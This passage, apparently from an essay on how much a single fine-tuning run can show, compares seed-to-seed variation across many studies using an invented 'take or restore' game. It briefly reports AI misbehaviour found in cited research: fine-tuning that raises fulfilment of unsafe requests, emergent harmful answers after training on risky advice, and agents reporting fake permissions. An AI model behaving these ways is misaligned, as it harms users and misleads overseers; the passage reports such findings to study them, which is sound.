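and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For t = 9.68, k is 0.1035, and the chance is Φ(1.105) − Φ(0.898) = 0.8655 − 0.8155 = 0.05.

The interval for the team's gap of 41 points is 41 ± 397, or −356 to 438. The difference between two percentages must lie between −100 and 100, so this interval includes every possible value.

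Zero is also an arbitrary origin, because the guarantee holds for X ± 9.68 |X − A| with any number A that the team fixes before seeing the result.

| Origin A, fixed in advance | 95% interval for an observed gap of 41 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −356 to 438 |
| 20 | −162 to 244 |
| 40 | 31 to 51 |

The same data give a uselessly wide interval or a narrow one, depending on a guess. Gerard (2026) explains why in *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters*. A closely related version of the interval has the form of an ordinary t-interval for two observations, where the second observation is the guess, A. One run can't provide a measure of spread, so the interval uses the distance between the result and the guess.

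The interval always contains A, so it can never exclude "no effect" when A = 0. When A = 40 it can, provided that the result falls between about 36 and 45. Correctly predicting a result that precisely is evidence of a sort, but few teams could do it for a new method, and choosing A after seeing the result voids the guarantee. The interval from 31 to 51 would also have missed the later estimate of 22.8.

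The multiplier of 9.68 is valid only for a normal distribution. Rodríguez shows that a multiplier of 19 is enough for any symmetric distribution with a single peak. If the restoring runs fall into two groups, the distribution of gaps has more than one peak, and neither guarantee applies. Portnoy and DasGupta, who extended these methods, call the results for a single quantity "mainly an intriguing curiosity".

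### Whether a run switched

Yes-or-no outcomes are an exception to the argument about variance. Suppose the team counts a run as "switched" if its checkpoint restores in more than half of its choices, and wants to know the share *r* of training seeds that produce a switch. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is r(1 − r), which depends only on *r*, so one run is enough to compute an interval for *r* without guessing the spread between runs.

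A single run gives an extremely wide interval for *r*, the chance that a run switches. The standard exact method keeps every value of *r* that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low. The original restoring run switched, and the chance of one success in one attempt is *r* itself, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The control run didn't switch, so its interval runs from 0% to 97.5%. These results fit a recipe that works nearly every time, but also one that works one time in 30 and happened to work this time.

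After ten runs, three of the five restoring checkpoints have switched, which gives an interval from 15% to 95%. Even if all five had switched, the lower limit would be only 48%.

### Borrowing the noise from elsewhere

Judging a 41-point gap too large to come from the training seeds, as most people would, assumes that scores vary little from seed to seed. If both conditions had the same standard deviation σ, the gap between two runs would have a standard deviation of σ√2. A 41-point gap would then be significant if it exceeded 1.96 × σ√2, which requires σ to be below about 15 points. In other words, a retrained model would rarely score more than about 30 points from its condition's average. That may well be true of a particular recipe, but the evidence has to come from repeated training runs, of that recipe or another.

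A noise estimate borrowed from other runs can work well when those runs are similar enough to the new one. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured variation between training seeds in image generators using FID, a score for how far generated images are from real ones. Across 76 combinations of model and training stage, the standard deviation between seeds was typically 1.3% of the score, and in most cases it was between 0.88% and 1.73%. A single new model with a score of 15 can therefore be given an error bar of 1.96 × 1.3% × 15, or ±0.38. Published methods often differ by only 0.1, which is smaller than that error bar. Borrowing the estimate is reasonable here because the percentage varied little across the 76 combinations, but it would be doubtful for a different kind of model or a different score.

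Even the other arm of the same experiment can give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. If the team had retrained only the control, because it was cheaper, it might have assumed that restoring runs vary by the same 7.6 points. The standard error for one restoring run against the average of five controls would then be 7.6 × √(1 + 1/5) = 8.3 points. With four degrees of freedom, the interval would extend 23 points either way. The original run at 62% would give an effect of 39 points with an interval from 16 to 62, which appears to rule out zero. The run at 19% would give −4 points with an interval from −27 to 19, which excludes the 22.8-point effect estimated from all ten runs. Both intervals are too narrow because the restoring runs vary three times as much as the controls. This could easily happen in practice, since a behaviour that training seldom changes has little room to vary.

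Variation between runs can also change with the amount of training data. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), which studied models that attach uncertainty to their predictions, reports that this variation need not fall steadily as the training set grows. It can jump at certain sizes, making a single run less reliable despite the extra data. An estimate of the variation from runs on 500 examples may therefore not hold for runs on 2,000.

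Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested another way to estimate noise, using the spread among the effects in a study with no repeated runs. Sengupta trained small language models with 16 combinations of five design changes, such as a new optimiser or extra normalisation. The analysis estimated 16 quantities: an overall average, five effects of single changes and ten interactions between pairs of changes. With one run per combination, these 16 quantities fit the 16 results perfectly, leaving no residual variation from which to estimate noise.

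Lenth's method, a standard remedy for such designs, assumes that most of the effects are zero, so their typical size reflects noise. It gave a standard error of 0.0102 for each effect, in the units of the model's loss. Sengupta then trained all 16 combinations again with a second seed and ran one of them a few more times. These repeats gave a standard deviation between runs of 0.0036.

Lenth's figure describes an effect averaged over 16 runs and the figure from the repeats describes a single run, so the two can't be compared directly. In this design, the standard error of an effect from one seed is half the standard deviation between runs. Lenth's figure therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs, nearly six times that of the repeats.

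Lenth's method overestimated the noise because many of the effects were real, and it treated their differences as chance. With that estimate, only the three largest changes were distinguishable from zero. With the estimate from the repeated runs, extra normalisation and several interactions were too. Extra normalisation lowered the loss by 0.019 with one seed and 0.020 with the other, but this agreement could be seen only after the second set of runs. Sengupta doesn't conclude that Lenth's method generally fails, and it may do well in studies where most changes have no effect. But it needs many effects to compare, and a team with one fine-tuned model and one control has only one difference.

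Two runs of one combination give a very imprecise estimate of its spread, so Sengupta pooled the differences between repeats across all 16 combinations. Pooling assumes that every combination varies by about the same amount. The invented restoring and control runs, with standard deviations of 22.4 and 7.6 points, would violate that assumption.

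## How much repeated training runs differ

In the invented example, the five runs on the restoring data had a standard deviation of 22.4 points, so it was unclear whether the effect was positive or negative. In real studies the standard deviation is sometimes a fraction of a point and sometimes large enough to reverse the result. Few people have measured it, because fine-tuning a large model several times is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. Many of the available estimates rest on three to five runs.

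### Three seeds and five withdrawn conclusions

When their Greek-reasoning models failed to beat the base model on accuracy, Kirouane and Petrocheilos blamed the training data and spent several weeks building five more datasets, none of which helped. They then trained a 36-billion-parameter Qwen with a rank-32 adapter three times, using the same data, settings and number of steps and changing only the training seed. They tested all three models on the same questions at temperature 0.

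| Training seed | Greek share of the reasoning | Answers without the requested final line | Logic score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.00 | 10% | 56.2 | 76.2 |
| 43 | 1.00 | 41% | 35.6 | 68.7 |
| 44 | 1.00 | 3% | 54.0 | 76.4 |

The average score has a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. The researchers had attributed accuracy differences to better data selection, a better corpus or a changed training schedule, but every one of those differences was smaller than that range. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. A separate control supported this decision for data selection. They had predicted that training on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning would raise the score by more than 2 points, but it gave 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the same number of examples picked at random.

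Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95% interval, based on the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, is 4.4 × √(2/7.38) to 4.4 × √(2/0.0506), or 2.3 to 27.7 points. This assumes that results follow a bell curve, which is doubtful here because two runs landed near 76 and one well below. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this pattern as an occasional failure rather than symmetric variation. They put the failure rate at roughly one run in three, but one failure in three attempts is consistent with any rate from 1% to 91%.

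A bad seed can lower a model's score without making the model less capable. In one configuration, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, but didn't affect its results on false or undecidable statements. The model had shifted towards answering "unknown" instead of "true".

The language of reasoning did not vary between seeds. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning traces was at least 90% Greek, and afterwards the Greek share was 1.00 with all three seeds. As the researchers acknowledge, a measure at its ceiling must look stable. The choice between "take" and "restore" shows why. At temperature 1, a model whose score for "restore" exceeds its score for "take" by *d* restores with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Three checkpoints with *d* = 5, 7 and 9 would look almost identical, restoring 99.3%, 99.9% and 99.99% of the time.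 Three checkpoints with *d* = −2, 0 and 2 have scores just as far apart, but would restore 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. The three Greek results are therefore good evidence that the training reliably switches the language, but poor evidence that the three models are alike internally.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos put more weight on the length of the reasoning, which has no such ceiling and was 132, 148 and 152 words in the three runs. Relative to its average, length was no steadier than accuracy, with a standard deviation of 7% of the average against 6% for accuracy. Length looks stable because fine-tuning changed it so much. The base model wrote a median of 1,010 words, so the drop was about 80 times the standard deviation in length between runs, while the effects on accuracy were at most about 1.5 times the standard deviation in accuracy.

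Behaviour, like accuracy, can vary widely between seeds. The rate of leaving out the requested answer line, for example, ranged from 3% to 41% across the same three seeds.

### When chance reverses a comparison

Suppose that the true effect of a change in training is δ, and that results in both conditions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a team trains once per condition, the chance that the worse recipe comes out ahead is

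Φ(−δ/(σ√2))

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With σ = 4.4 points, a true effect of 3.2 points comes out backwards 30% of the time, and one of 6.3 points 16% of the time. These are two of the effects that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured, and they could not afford the extra runs needed to settle either. The uncertainty about σ matters as well. Across its interval from 2.3 to 27.7, the chance of a reversal for the 6.3-point effect goes from 3% to 44%.

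The result is similar for the invented game. With an effect of 22.8 points and standard deviations of 22.4 and 7.6, the formula (with √(22.4² + 7.6²) in place of σ√2) gives a 17% chance of a reversal. Five of the 25 possible pairs of runs were actually reversed.

One of the accuracy effects held up because it was measured across groups of runs. Models trained only on examples with written reasoning averaged 73.6 over six runs, while models that then trained further on a mix including ordinary conversation averaged 66.7 over nine. The 6.9-point gap is smaller than the gap between two seeds of one configuration, but averages vary less than single runs, and with σ = 4.4 the gap is about three standard errors. Runs in the first group scored higher in 52 of the 54 pairwise comparisons, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0008.

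However, the fifteen runs used several versions of the data, which were unevenly spread across the two groups. Shuffling labels only within each version allows 16 arrangements and gives a p-value of 0.125, which is weak evidence for the effect. With OpenAI's open model Gpt-OSS the order was reversed, 62.5 against 68.1. That comparison had one run per condition, so the reversal could reflect a real difference between the models or an unlucky seed.

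### Large shifts and small ones

A shift that is large compared with the variation between seeds shows up in every run, and a small one changes sign from run to run. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), for example, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, five times in each of four conditions. Three conditions were meant to shift its preferences between sentence structures, and the fourth was a control.

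| Condition | Measured shift, by run | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | +0.76, +0.68, +0.84, +0.71, +0.66 | +0.73 | 0.07 |
| Attenuated | −0.47, −0.39, −0.49, −0.42, −0.38 | −0.43 | 0.05 |
| Reverse | −0.32, −0.24, −0.35, −0.28, −0.26 | −0.29 | 0.04 |
| Control | +0.05, +0.01, +0.06, −0.02, +0.04 | +0.03 | 0.03 |

The control has the smallest standard deviation of the four conditions and is the only one whose effect changes sign between runs. Its average is less than one standard deviation from zero, so about one run in five should have the opposite sign. The amplified average is ten standard deviations from zero. A single training run would have shown the right direction in the first three conditions, but in the control it could have shown a tiny effect in either direction.

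*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast between methods of improving a model's maths. All of the methods trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-8B in three rounds. In majority-vote self-training, the model answers each problem eight times and trains on the solutions that reach its most common answer. Across three seeds, this method changed accuracy on 175 problems by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Sampling error can't explain the spread, because with 128 answers per problem it was about half a point at most. A new seed may change the training examples as well as their order, since the model writes them itself. STaR, which keeps only solutions that reach the known correct answer, gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points on every seed.

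The first seed alone would have supported a false ranking of majority-vote training and STaR. On that seed, majority-vote training lost 0.55 problems for every problem gained and STaR lost 0.70, so majority voting appeared less harmful. On the other two seeds, majority voting lost 1.53 and 1.33 problems for every problem gained, and STaR lost 0.74 and 0.45. Pooling the problems from those two seeds would have given p = 0.0076 for the difference. Xu and colleagues did not rely on that figure because it treats problems as the unit of replication, when the instability is between training runs.

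On competition problems from AIME, majority voting again raised accuracy in some runs and lowered it in others, with changes of +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. Training on solutions from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, raised it by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points. The second result is convincing because the gains are large compared with their spread. Agreement in direction alone would be weak evidence, since three runs would all move in the same direction one time in four even if the average effect were zero. The 95% t-interval for the stronger model's effect is 11 to 18 points, compared with −9 to 9 for majority voting on the 175 problems.

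Large shifts in a model's beliefs can be just as repeatable. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to give them particular beliefs or habits. As a side effect, the models began to treat unrelated made-up companies and drugs as real. The researchers compared the usual method, which trains the finished chat model, with one that trains an adapter on the earlier, pre-trained model and then adds it to the chat model. The second method preserved much more of the distinction between real and made-up things. When they repeated the comparison with three seeds for one habit on Qwen3-14B, its advantage stayed between 37 and 44 points.

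Repeated training runs can change a model's behaviour in the same direction but by different amounts. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests and scored it by the share it fulfilled. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, so a single run would have revealed the problem. The size of the increase depended on the seed, and in the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over one dataset, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

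That 9-point range appears to come from tests at temperature 0.7, so it reflects randomness in sampling as well as in training. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, five tests of one unchanged model would typically span up to 4.6 points, so sampling might explain as much as half of the range. A 9-point range doesn't undermine the finding that fine-tuning weakens safety, but it would seriously undermine a claim that a new safeguard lowers harmfulness from 0.82 to 0.73 if that claim rested on one run each. Fraser and colleagues found, for example, that Llama's average harmfulness was higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded otherwise.

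Both patterns can occur within one project. *ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) describes a Turkish chat model with 151 million parameters. Three seeds of one recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, nearly as wide a range as the 75 to 82 spanned by the last fourteen checkpoints, which came from every recipe tried. On a test of whether the model remembers a user's name after a long story, the same three seeds failed 46, 30 and 59 times. The most helpful seed was therefore the worst at remembering names, so which seed looked best depended on the test. Adding a missing class of examples raised refusals of requests about dangerous agents from 34 of 64 to 64 of 64, and Teke reports that such repairs then held across seeds, although 64 of 64, like the Greek share, is a ceiling.

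### Runs that succeed or fail

Sometimes the runs form two groups, with few or none in between. Researchers noticed this early with BERT, a 2018 language model often fine-tuned to classify text. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT's large version across four tasks. Within each task, the runs differed only in the order of the data and the starting values of a final layer holding 0.0006% of the model's parameters. On sentiment classification, with 67,000 training examples, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 2,500 examples, it was 6.9 points. The order of the data and the starting values contributed about equally to this variation.

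Much of the variation on the small datasets came from runs that failed partway through training and did little better than always guessing the most common answer. On two of the tasks, the distribution of scores had two peaks. Picking the best of the hundreds of runs raised the RTE score to 77.3, compared with about 70 in earlier publications with the same model. A new method that scored 7 points above one published BERT result might therefore have scored no higher than BERT with a lucky seed.

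Some of the spread between runs comes from the limited size of the test set rather than from real differences between models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs fine-tuning each of two sizes of BERT to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With the test-set effect removed, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08. The smaller model's runs were nearly equivalent in quality, though they got different test questions right, while the larger model's runs did differ in quality.

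Runs that perform similarly on the task they were trained for can also differ widely on a new one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. On new examples similar to the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But when tested on whether they knew that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups on this type of example: models that used the grammar with some success, and models that failed because they mostly compared which words appeared. A team testing take or restore with new partners or a new game should expect more variation between seeds than on the training game,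 even if the seeds agree closely on the training game.

Repeated runs of more recent models can also fall into separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was questions, nearly all the models scored close to 0% because they didn't produce valid choices. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the rate for random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs reached about 25%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is three times the size, all the runs reached that level at 10%.

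Replacing whole layers adds far more randomness than starting a new LoRA adapter, so the 80 runs don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning runs would split into two groups. They do show that a split can be limited to a certain range of data and model sizes. The split didn't come from the all-or-nothing scoring of answers, because the two groups also appeared in the loss.

In such cases the average describes none of the runs. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), for example, reports training a language model from scratch with eight seeds. Five runs reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The average of all eight is about 23, well above any of the successful runs and far below the worst failure.

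For two groups, the average is

θ = r·m₁ + (1 − r)·m₀

where *r* is the share of runs that succeed, m₁ is the average among successes and m₀ is the average among failures. The five invented restoring runs have three successes averaging 62% and two failures averaging 21.5%, so θ = 0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 21.5 = 45.8%. Suppose a change to the recipe raises θ to 53.9%. It might have raised the success rate from 60% to 80%, or it might have left that alone and raised the successful models from 62% to 75.5%. A team that trains only once should prefer the first change. A team that can train several models and keep the best may prefer the second. Zhao and colleagues therefore also reported the share of successful runs and the average among them in their experiments on addition.

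Training runs that all fail can fail at different times. Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the reward. On the AIME setup, three runs received the same data in the same order, and all collapsed into endless repetition, one after the first update, one after the second and one after the third. Testing after the first update would have found one broken model and two that still worked, suggesting a failure rate of one in three, although all three runs eventually failed.

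### The copy of the base model

Sellam and colleagues trained the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT with different seeds, in an early attempt to see how much the base model's seed matters. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task on a standard set of language tasks. The original BERT scored within the range of the copies on most tasks, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did on a reading test. Small differences in the training setup may partly explain these exceptions.

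Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that seeds had a much larger effect in small models. They pretrained 278 models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines joining cities, using questions where all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and 216 of the 278 models scored at or below the level the researchers treat as failure.

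They also fine-tuned seven of these models with 14 seeds each. Results depended much on the fine-tuning seed only for borderline models. The others either generalised well with nearly every seed or kept failing. If language models behave in the same way, five fine-tuning runs that agree may show only that this base model is far from borderline, and the same recipe could fail just as consistently on another copy. But language models may not behave this way, because the cities task is artificial and the models tested here are tiny.

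### Changing the data is not changing the seed

Results can also be fragile in a way that new seeds don't reveal. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The second seemed to remove this behaviour after only 40 examples, and the change seemed to last, since the third stage did not bring the behaviour back.

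The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened the safe answers to match, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misbehave again. The apparent finding about how models recover from bad training depended heavily on the length of the answers.

The model would have trained on the same long answers with any seed, so this is not seed-to-seed variation. Ten runs on the original data might all have shown the rapid cure, and the team still could not have told whether the safety of the advice or its length caused it. In take or restore, the examples of restoring might happen to contain longer explanations than the control examples. Retraining both conditions with more seeds would then only measure the combined effect of restoring and length more precisely. To separate the two, the team would have to match the lengths and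 train again.

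## What a single run can show

With one training run per condition, the team can still learn a good deal from a one-run diagnostic. This is a check that the team reports as a description of its checkpoints, not as an estimate of an effect.

### Whether the pipeline works

A first run can show whether the data, training code, game and scorer work together. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (also titled *What Broke & Why*), Verma (2026) tried to move a search agent from Qwen3-4B to the newer Qwen3.5-4B. Training crashed on the first step because the software lacked a library for the new model's unusual layers. Lowering the learning rate and using smaller batches didn't help. Verma notes that a 30-second test, checking for the library and running one training step, would have caught the problem.

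A single run can also expose a flaw in the test itself. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied midtraining, which here means training a model on documents about how an AI should behave, after general pretraining and before fine-tuning. The test was a game in which the model assigns trading voyages to crews, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The first version of the charter left some cases undecided. In those cases models chose the cheapest remaining crew, so the researchers could not tell the two motives apart. They discovered the problem by testing one midtrained model, which was enough because the fault was in the game's rules, and these do not depend on the training seed.

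A bad score is harder to interpret because either the training or the test may be at fault. In Verma's first test of one maths model, a limit of 512 tokens cut off the reasoning before the answer, so the model looked broken. It scored 90.5% after Verma switched off reasoning, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and made answer extraction stricter. Running the base model through the same test helps to tell a training fault from a test fault.

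### One example and one counterexample

A single run can show that a fine-tuning recipe can produce a behaviour. If the base model restores in 8% of its choices and the fine-tuned model in 62%, the recipe has produced a model that mostly restores for at least one training seed. One restoring move would not show this, because the base model makes such moves too.

A single run can also refute a universal claim. Baines and colleagues midtrained the 110-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter later conflicted with the cheapest choice, the model followed the charter in 90% of cases. They then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. That one result disproves the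 claim that midtraining on this scale always withstands a little contrary data. It does not disprove the claim that midtraining usually does, although the rate also fell in two smaller models, from 65% to 9% and from 75% to 5%.

Both inferences fail if the scorer misreads the moves.

If a team trains ten models and shows only the one that restores, it is still true that the recipe can produce such a model, but the result is much weaker evidence about how often it does. When a team has trained only one model and that model switches to restoring, the 95% interval excludes success rates below 2.5%. If we know only that at least one of ten models switched, the interval excludes only rates below 0.25%, because a recipe that works one time in 400 still has a 2.5% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. Readers can't make this correction unless the team reports the other nine runs.

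Reporting only the best run also inflates the score. Suppose a team trained three of the five invented restoring models and published only the highest score. Across all possible sets of three, the published score would average 64%, while the average for all five models is 45.8%.

### Whether this checkpoint differs from the base model

The restoring checkpoint and the base model are 54 points apart. If choices within a rollout are as strongly correlated as before, the 95% interval is about 44 to 64 points, so the two models clearly differ in this game.

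The difference between a fine-tuned model and its base might change with the settings. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model that beat its base by 16.7 points when both always picked the most probable token. With reasoning mode on, it did 23.6 points worse than its base, averaged over four seeds. Verma therefore insists on running both models through the same script. Even an unchanged script can give different results after a software update. One of Verma's results failed to reproduce because a library had changed, which at first looked like a difference between seeds. A team that measured its base model months ago should measure it again alongside the fine-tuned one.

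The difference also has to be large compared with the testing noise. The maths model scored 90.5%, and its base model scored 89.5%. Verma calculates that with 200 questions each, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the 1-point lead is no evidence of improvement.

Selection can also happen within one training run, because the run produces many saved checkpoints to choose from. One of Verma's search-agent checkpoints scored 66.7% on a test of about 36 trivia questions, where the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way. On 500 questions it scored 55.6%, and the score differences Verma had been using to choose between checkpoints disappeared.

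### Whether a larger study is worth paying for

A single run is often most valuable for checking the setup before a full experiment. Baines and colleagues recommend a small trial before full midtraining: train an ordinary chat model on the documents to see whether it can learn the setting and whether the test can distinguish the competing motives. They skipped this step at first and wasted both their own time and computing time.

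An unlucky seed can make a good method look ineffective. Two of the five invented restoring runs scored below 25%, little better than the controls. If that is the true failure rate, a team that gives up after one poor run will abandon the method 40% of the time, or 16% if it waits for two poor runs in a row. A first run at 62% is therefore a good reason to pay for more runs. A team whose first run scores 24% has only a weak reason to stop, unless training is so expensive that it would accept only a method that works nearly every time.

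### The case that one seed is enough

Verma argues that a single seed is defensible if the spread within one run shows that the variation between seeds must be small. For example, results for EAGLE-3, a text-drafting technique, varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 percentage points across temperatures. Verma put a bound of ±2 points on them without a second run. Verma accepts single seeds for speed measurements on similar grounds, but not for small gains from training or claims that a method is stable across runs.

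These verdicts seem right, but the principle behind them is too broad. Spread within a trial is informative when a new seed would change only what already varies within the trial. In the EAGLE-3 test, random variation in sampling already differs from prompt to prompt, and a second trial of the same system would add more variation of the same kind. But rollouts from one fine-tuned checkpoint all come from a single training run, so their spread can't show how much chance in that run affected the results.

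Another chapter of Verma's book makes the same distinction, listing the spread between prompts as useful for an interval around one evaluation but not for deciding how many seeds a claim needs. Verma also had to retract a finding, based on one seed, that a compressed 4-bit format for the weights gave the same quality as the usual 16-bit one.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, defends using a single seed for a different purpose. Xu looked for the attention heads (components that draw information from earlier text) that let a model continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". Xu disabled the suspected heads to see whether accuracy fell and, as a control, disabled the same number of heads chosen at random from the same layers. A new seed here means a new random choice of control heads, without retraining the model. Xu considers one seed adequate when the control's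 effect is small and one-sided, and recommends at least five when it is large or in an unexpected direction.

To check this, Xu drew eight more random sets for each of three models. The table gives accuracy on the pattern task.

| Model | All heads working | Suspected heads disabled | First random set | Average of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
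| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |

The first draw was typical for OLMo, and one was enough, but for Pythia it was the most extreme of the nine. Xu's rule worked as intended for Pythia, since the draw's size looked suspicious and the rule therefore required more draws.

The rule is weak because it uses one draw to decide whether one draw is enough. The six Pythia draws between the highest and lowest average 5.9%, less than 2 points above the accuracy with all heads working. If one of those had come first, Xu would probably have seen a small effect and stopped, unaware that other draws ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%. The lowest draw reduced accuracy nearly as much as disabling the suspected heads did, so on its own it would have suggested that those heads mattered no more than others.

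Testing another random draw of heads takes only a few minutes, so there is little reason to stop at one. But more draws on one trained copy describe only that copy, so they can't replace training with another seed. When Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, all six copies learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but they used different sets of heads. In one copy the heads were all in the first layer, and in another they were in the last two.

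### One model per condition, many episodes

Baines and colleagues worked with models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. They explain that testing a model on many more episodes takes little compute compared with retraining it, so most of their results come from one model per condition, with 3,000 assignments each in the main table. They list the reliance on one model per condition as a limitation, and where they plot error bars for a second task, they note in the caption that the bars come from a single training seed. Anthropic could repeat training more often in a toy midtraining experiment, in which models learned broader values from examples of cheese preferences, and its error bars cover four training seeds.

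As a partial check, Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning stage several times for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with 16 million tokens of charter midtraining. They plot how the resulting models behaved but state no standard deviation, so the repeats don't give an error bar for the other comparisons. The repeats all started from the same midtrained model, so they don't capture random variation in the midtraining. The paper's main result also comes from a much larger model than the one used for the repeats.

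Their control models give a rough idea of the missing variation. Four 12-billion-parameter controls had the same fine-tuning and differed only in how much unrelated text they had read beforehand. They followed the charter in 21%, 29%, 18% and 22% of cases, a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Four 27-billion-parameter controls scored 40%, 32%, 26% and 43%, a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Testing noise should account for only about one point. The amount of text may have caused some of the spread, although the scores don't rise or fall steadily with it.

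By that standard, the main result is reliable. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of cases after charter midtraining, 37% after control midtraining and 5% after midtraining on profit, and the drop from 90% to 13% is larger still. A smaller finding is less reliable. Midtraining raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 26% to 37% on charter rules that never decided a fine-tuning example. If single runs vary by 7.7 points, two runs of the same recipe would often differ by 11 points. GLM-4.5-Air's rise on the same measure, from 19% to 53%, is much harder to attribute to chance. Baines and colleagues call this kind of generalisation inconsistent, and some of the inconsistency may come from having one run per model.

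### A careful report on one run

*NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests a skill close to restoring. An agent must suspend an action when its permission or supporting evidence lapses, leave other work alone, and resume the action once the problem is fixed. Abouzahra fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B once on 12,302 example decisions and compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 150 scenarios.

| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
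|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the policy | 45.2% | 83.8% |
| Newly blocked actions that the model suspended | 5% | 71% |
| Valid resumptions | 0 of 1 | 39 of 40 |
| Fake permissions that the model reported | 114 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

The recovery rate of 39 out of 40 is nearly perfect, but its denominator depends on the model's own earlier decisions, because a model can resume only what it has suspended. The scenarios contained 71 points at which the policy called for resuming an action, and the fine-tuned model succeeded at 55% of them. Abouzahra gives both denominators and warns against comparing the two models' rates as if both models had had the same opportunities.

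The two models also differed in quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. The original ran in a roughly 4-bit format and the fine-tuned model in an 8-bit one. Abouzahra therefore states that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of quantisation. The difference is unlikely to explain a gain of 39 points, but testing the original in the 8-bit format would show whether it does, without further training.

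Abouzahra is equally cautious about a second fine-tuned checkpoint, trained on a simpler set of scenarios. It wrongly suspended 26 of 34 actions that still had valid support, while the first checkpoint suspended none of them. Abouzahra calls this consistent with the richer scenarios having taught the model to notice surviving support, but does not claim a causal effect because there was only one checkpoint per dataset. Abouzahra also warns that the confidence intervals cover variation between scenarios, not between training seeds. The abstract is less careful, stating that the "exploratory" fine-tuning increased accuracy but not mentioning quantisation or the single seed.

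The last row of the table is a good example of what one run can establish. Both fine-tuned checkpoints stopped reporting fake permissions altogether. Two checkpoints are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are reason enough to test for it before deploying any model trained this way.

### Two ways to report the same result

Here is how the team in the invented example might overstate its findings:

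> Training on examples of restoring makes models cooperative. In 1,000 decisions, our method raised restoring from 8% to 62% (95% confidence interval 59% to 65%). It outperformed the control by 41 points, which shows that the content of the examples caused the improvement.
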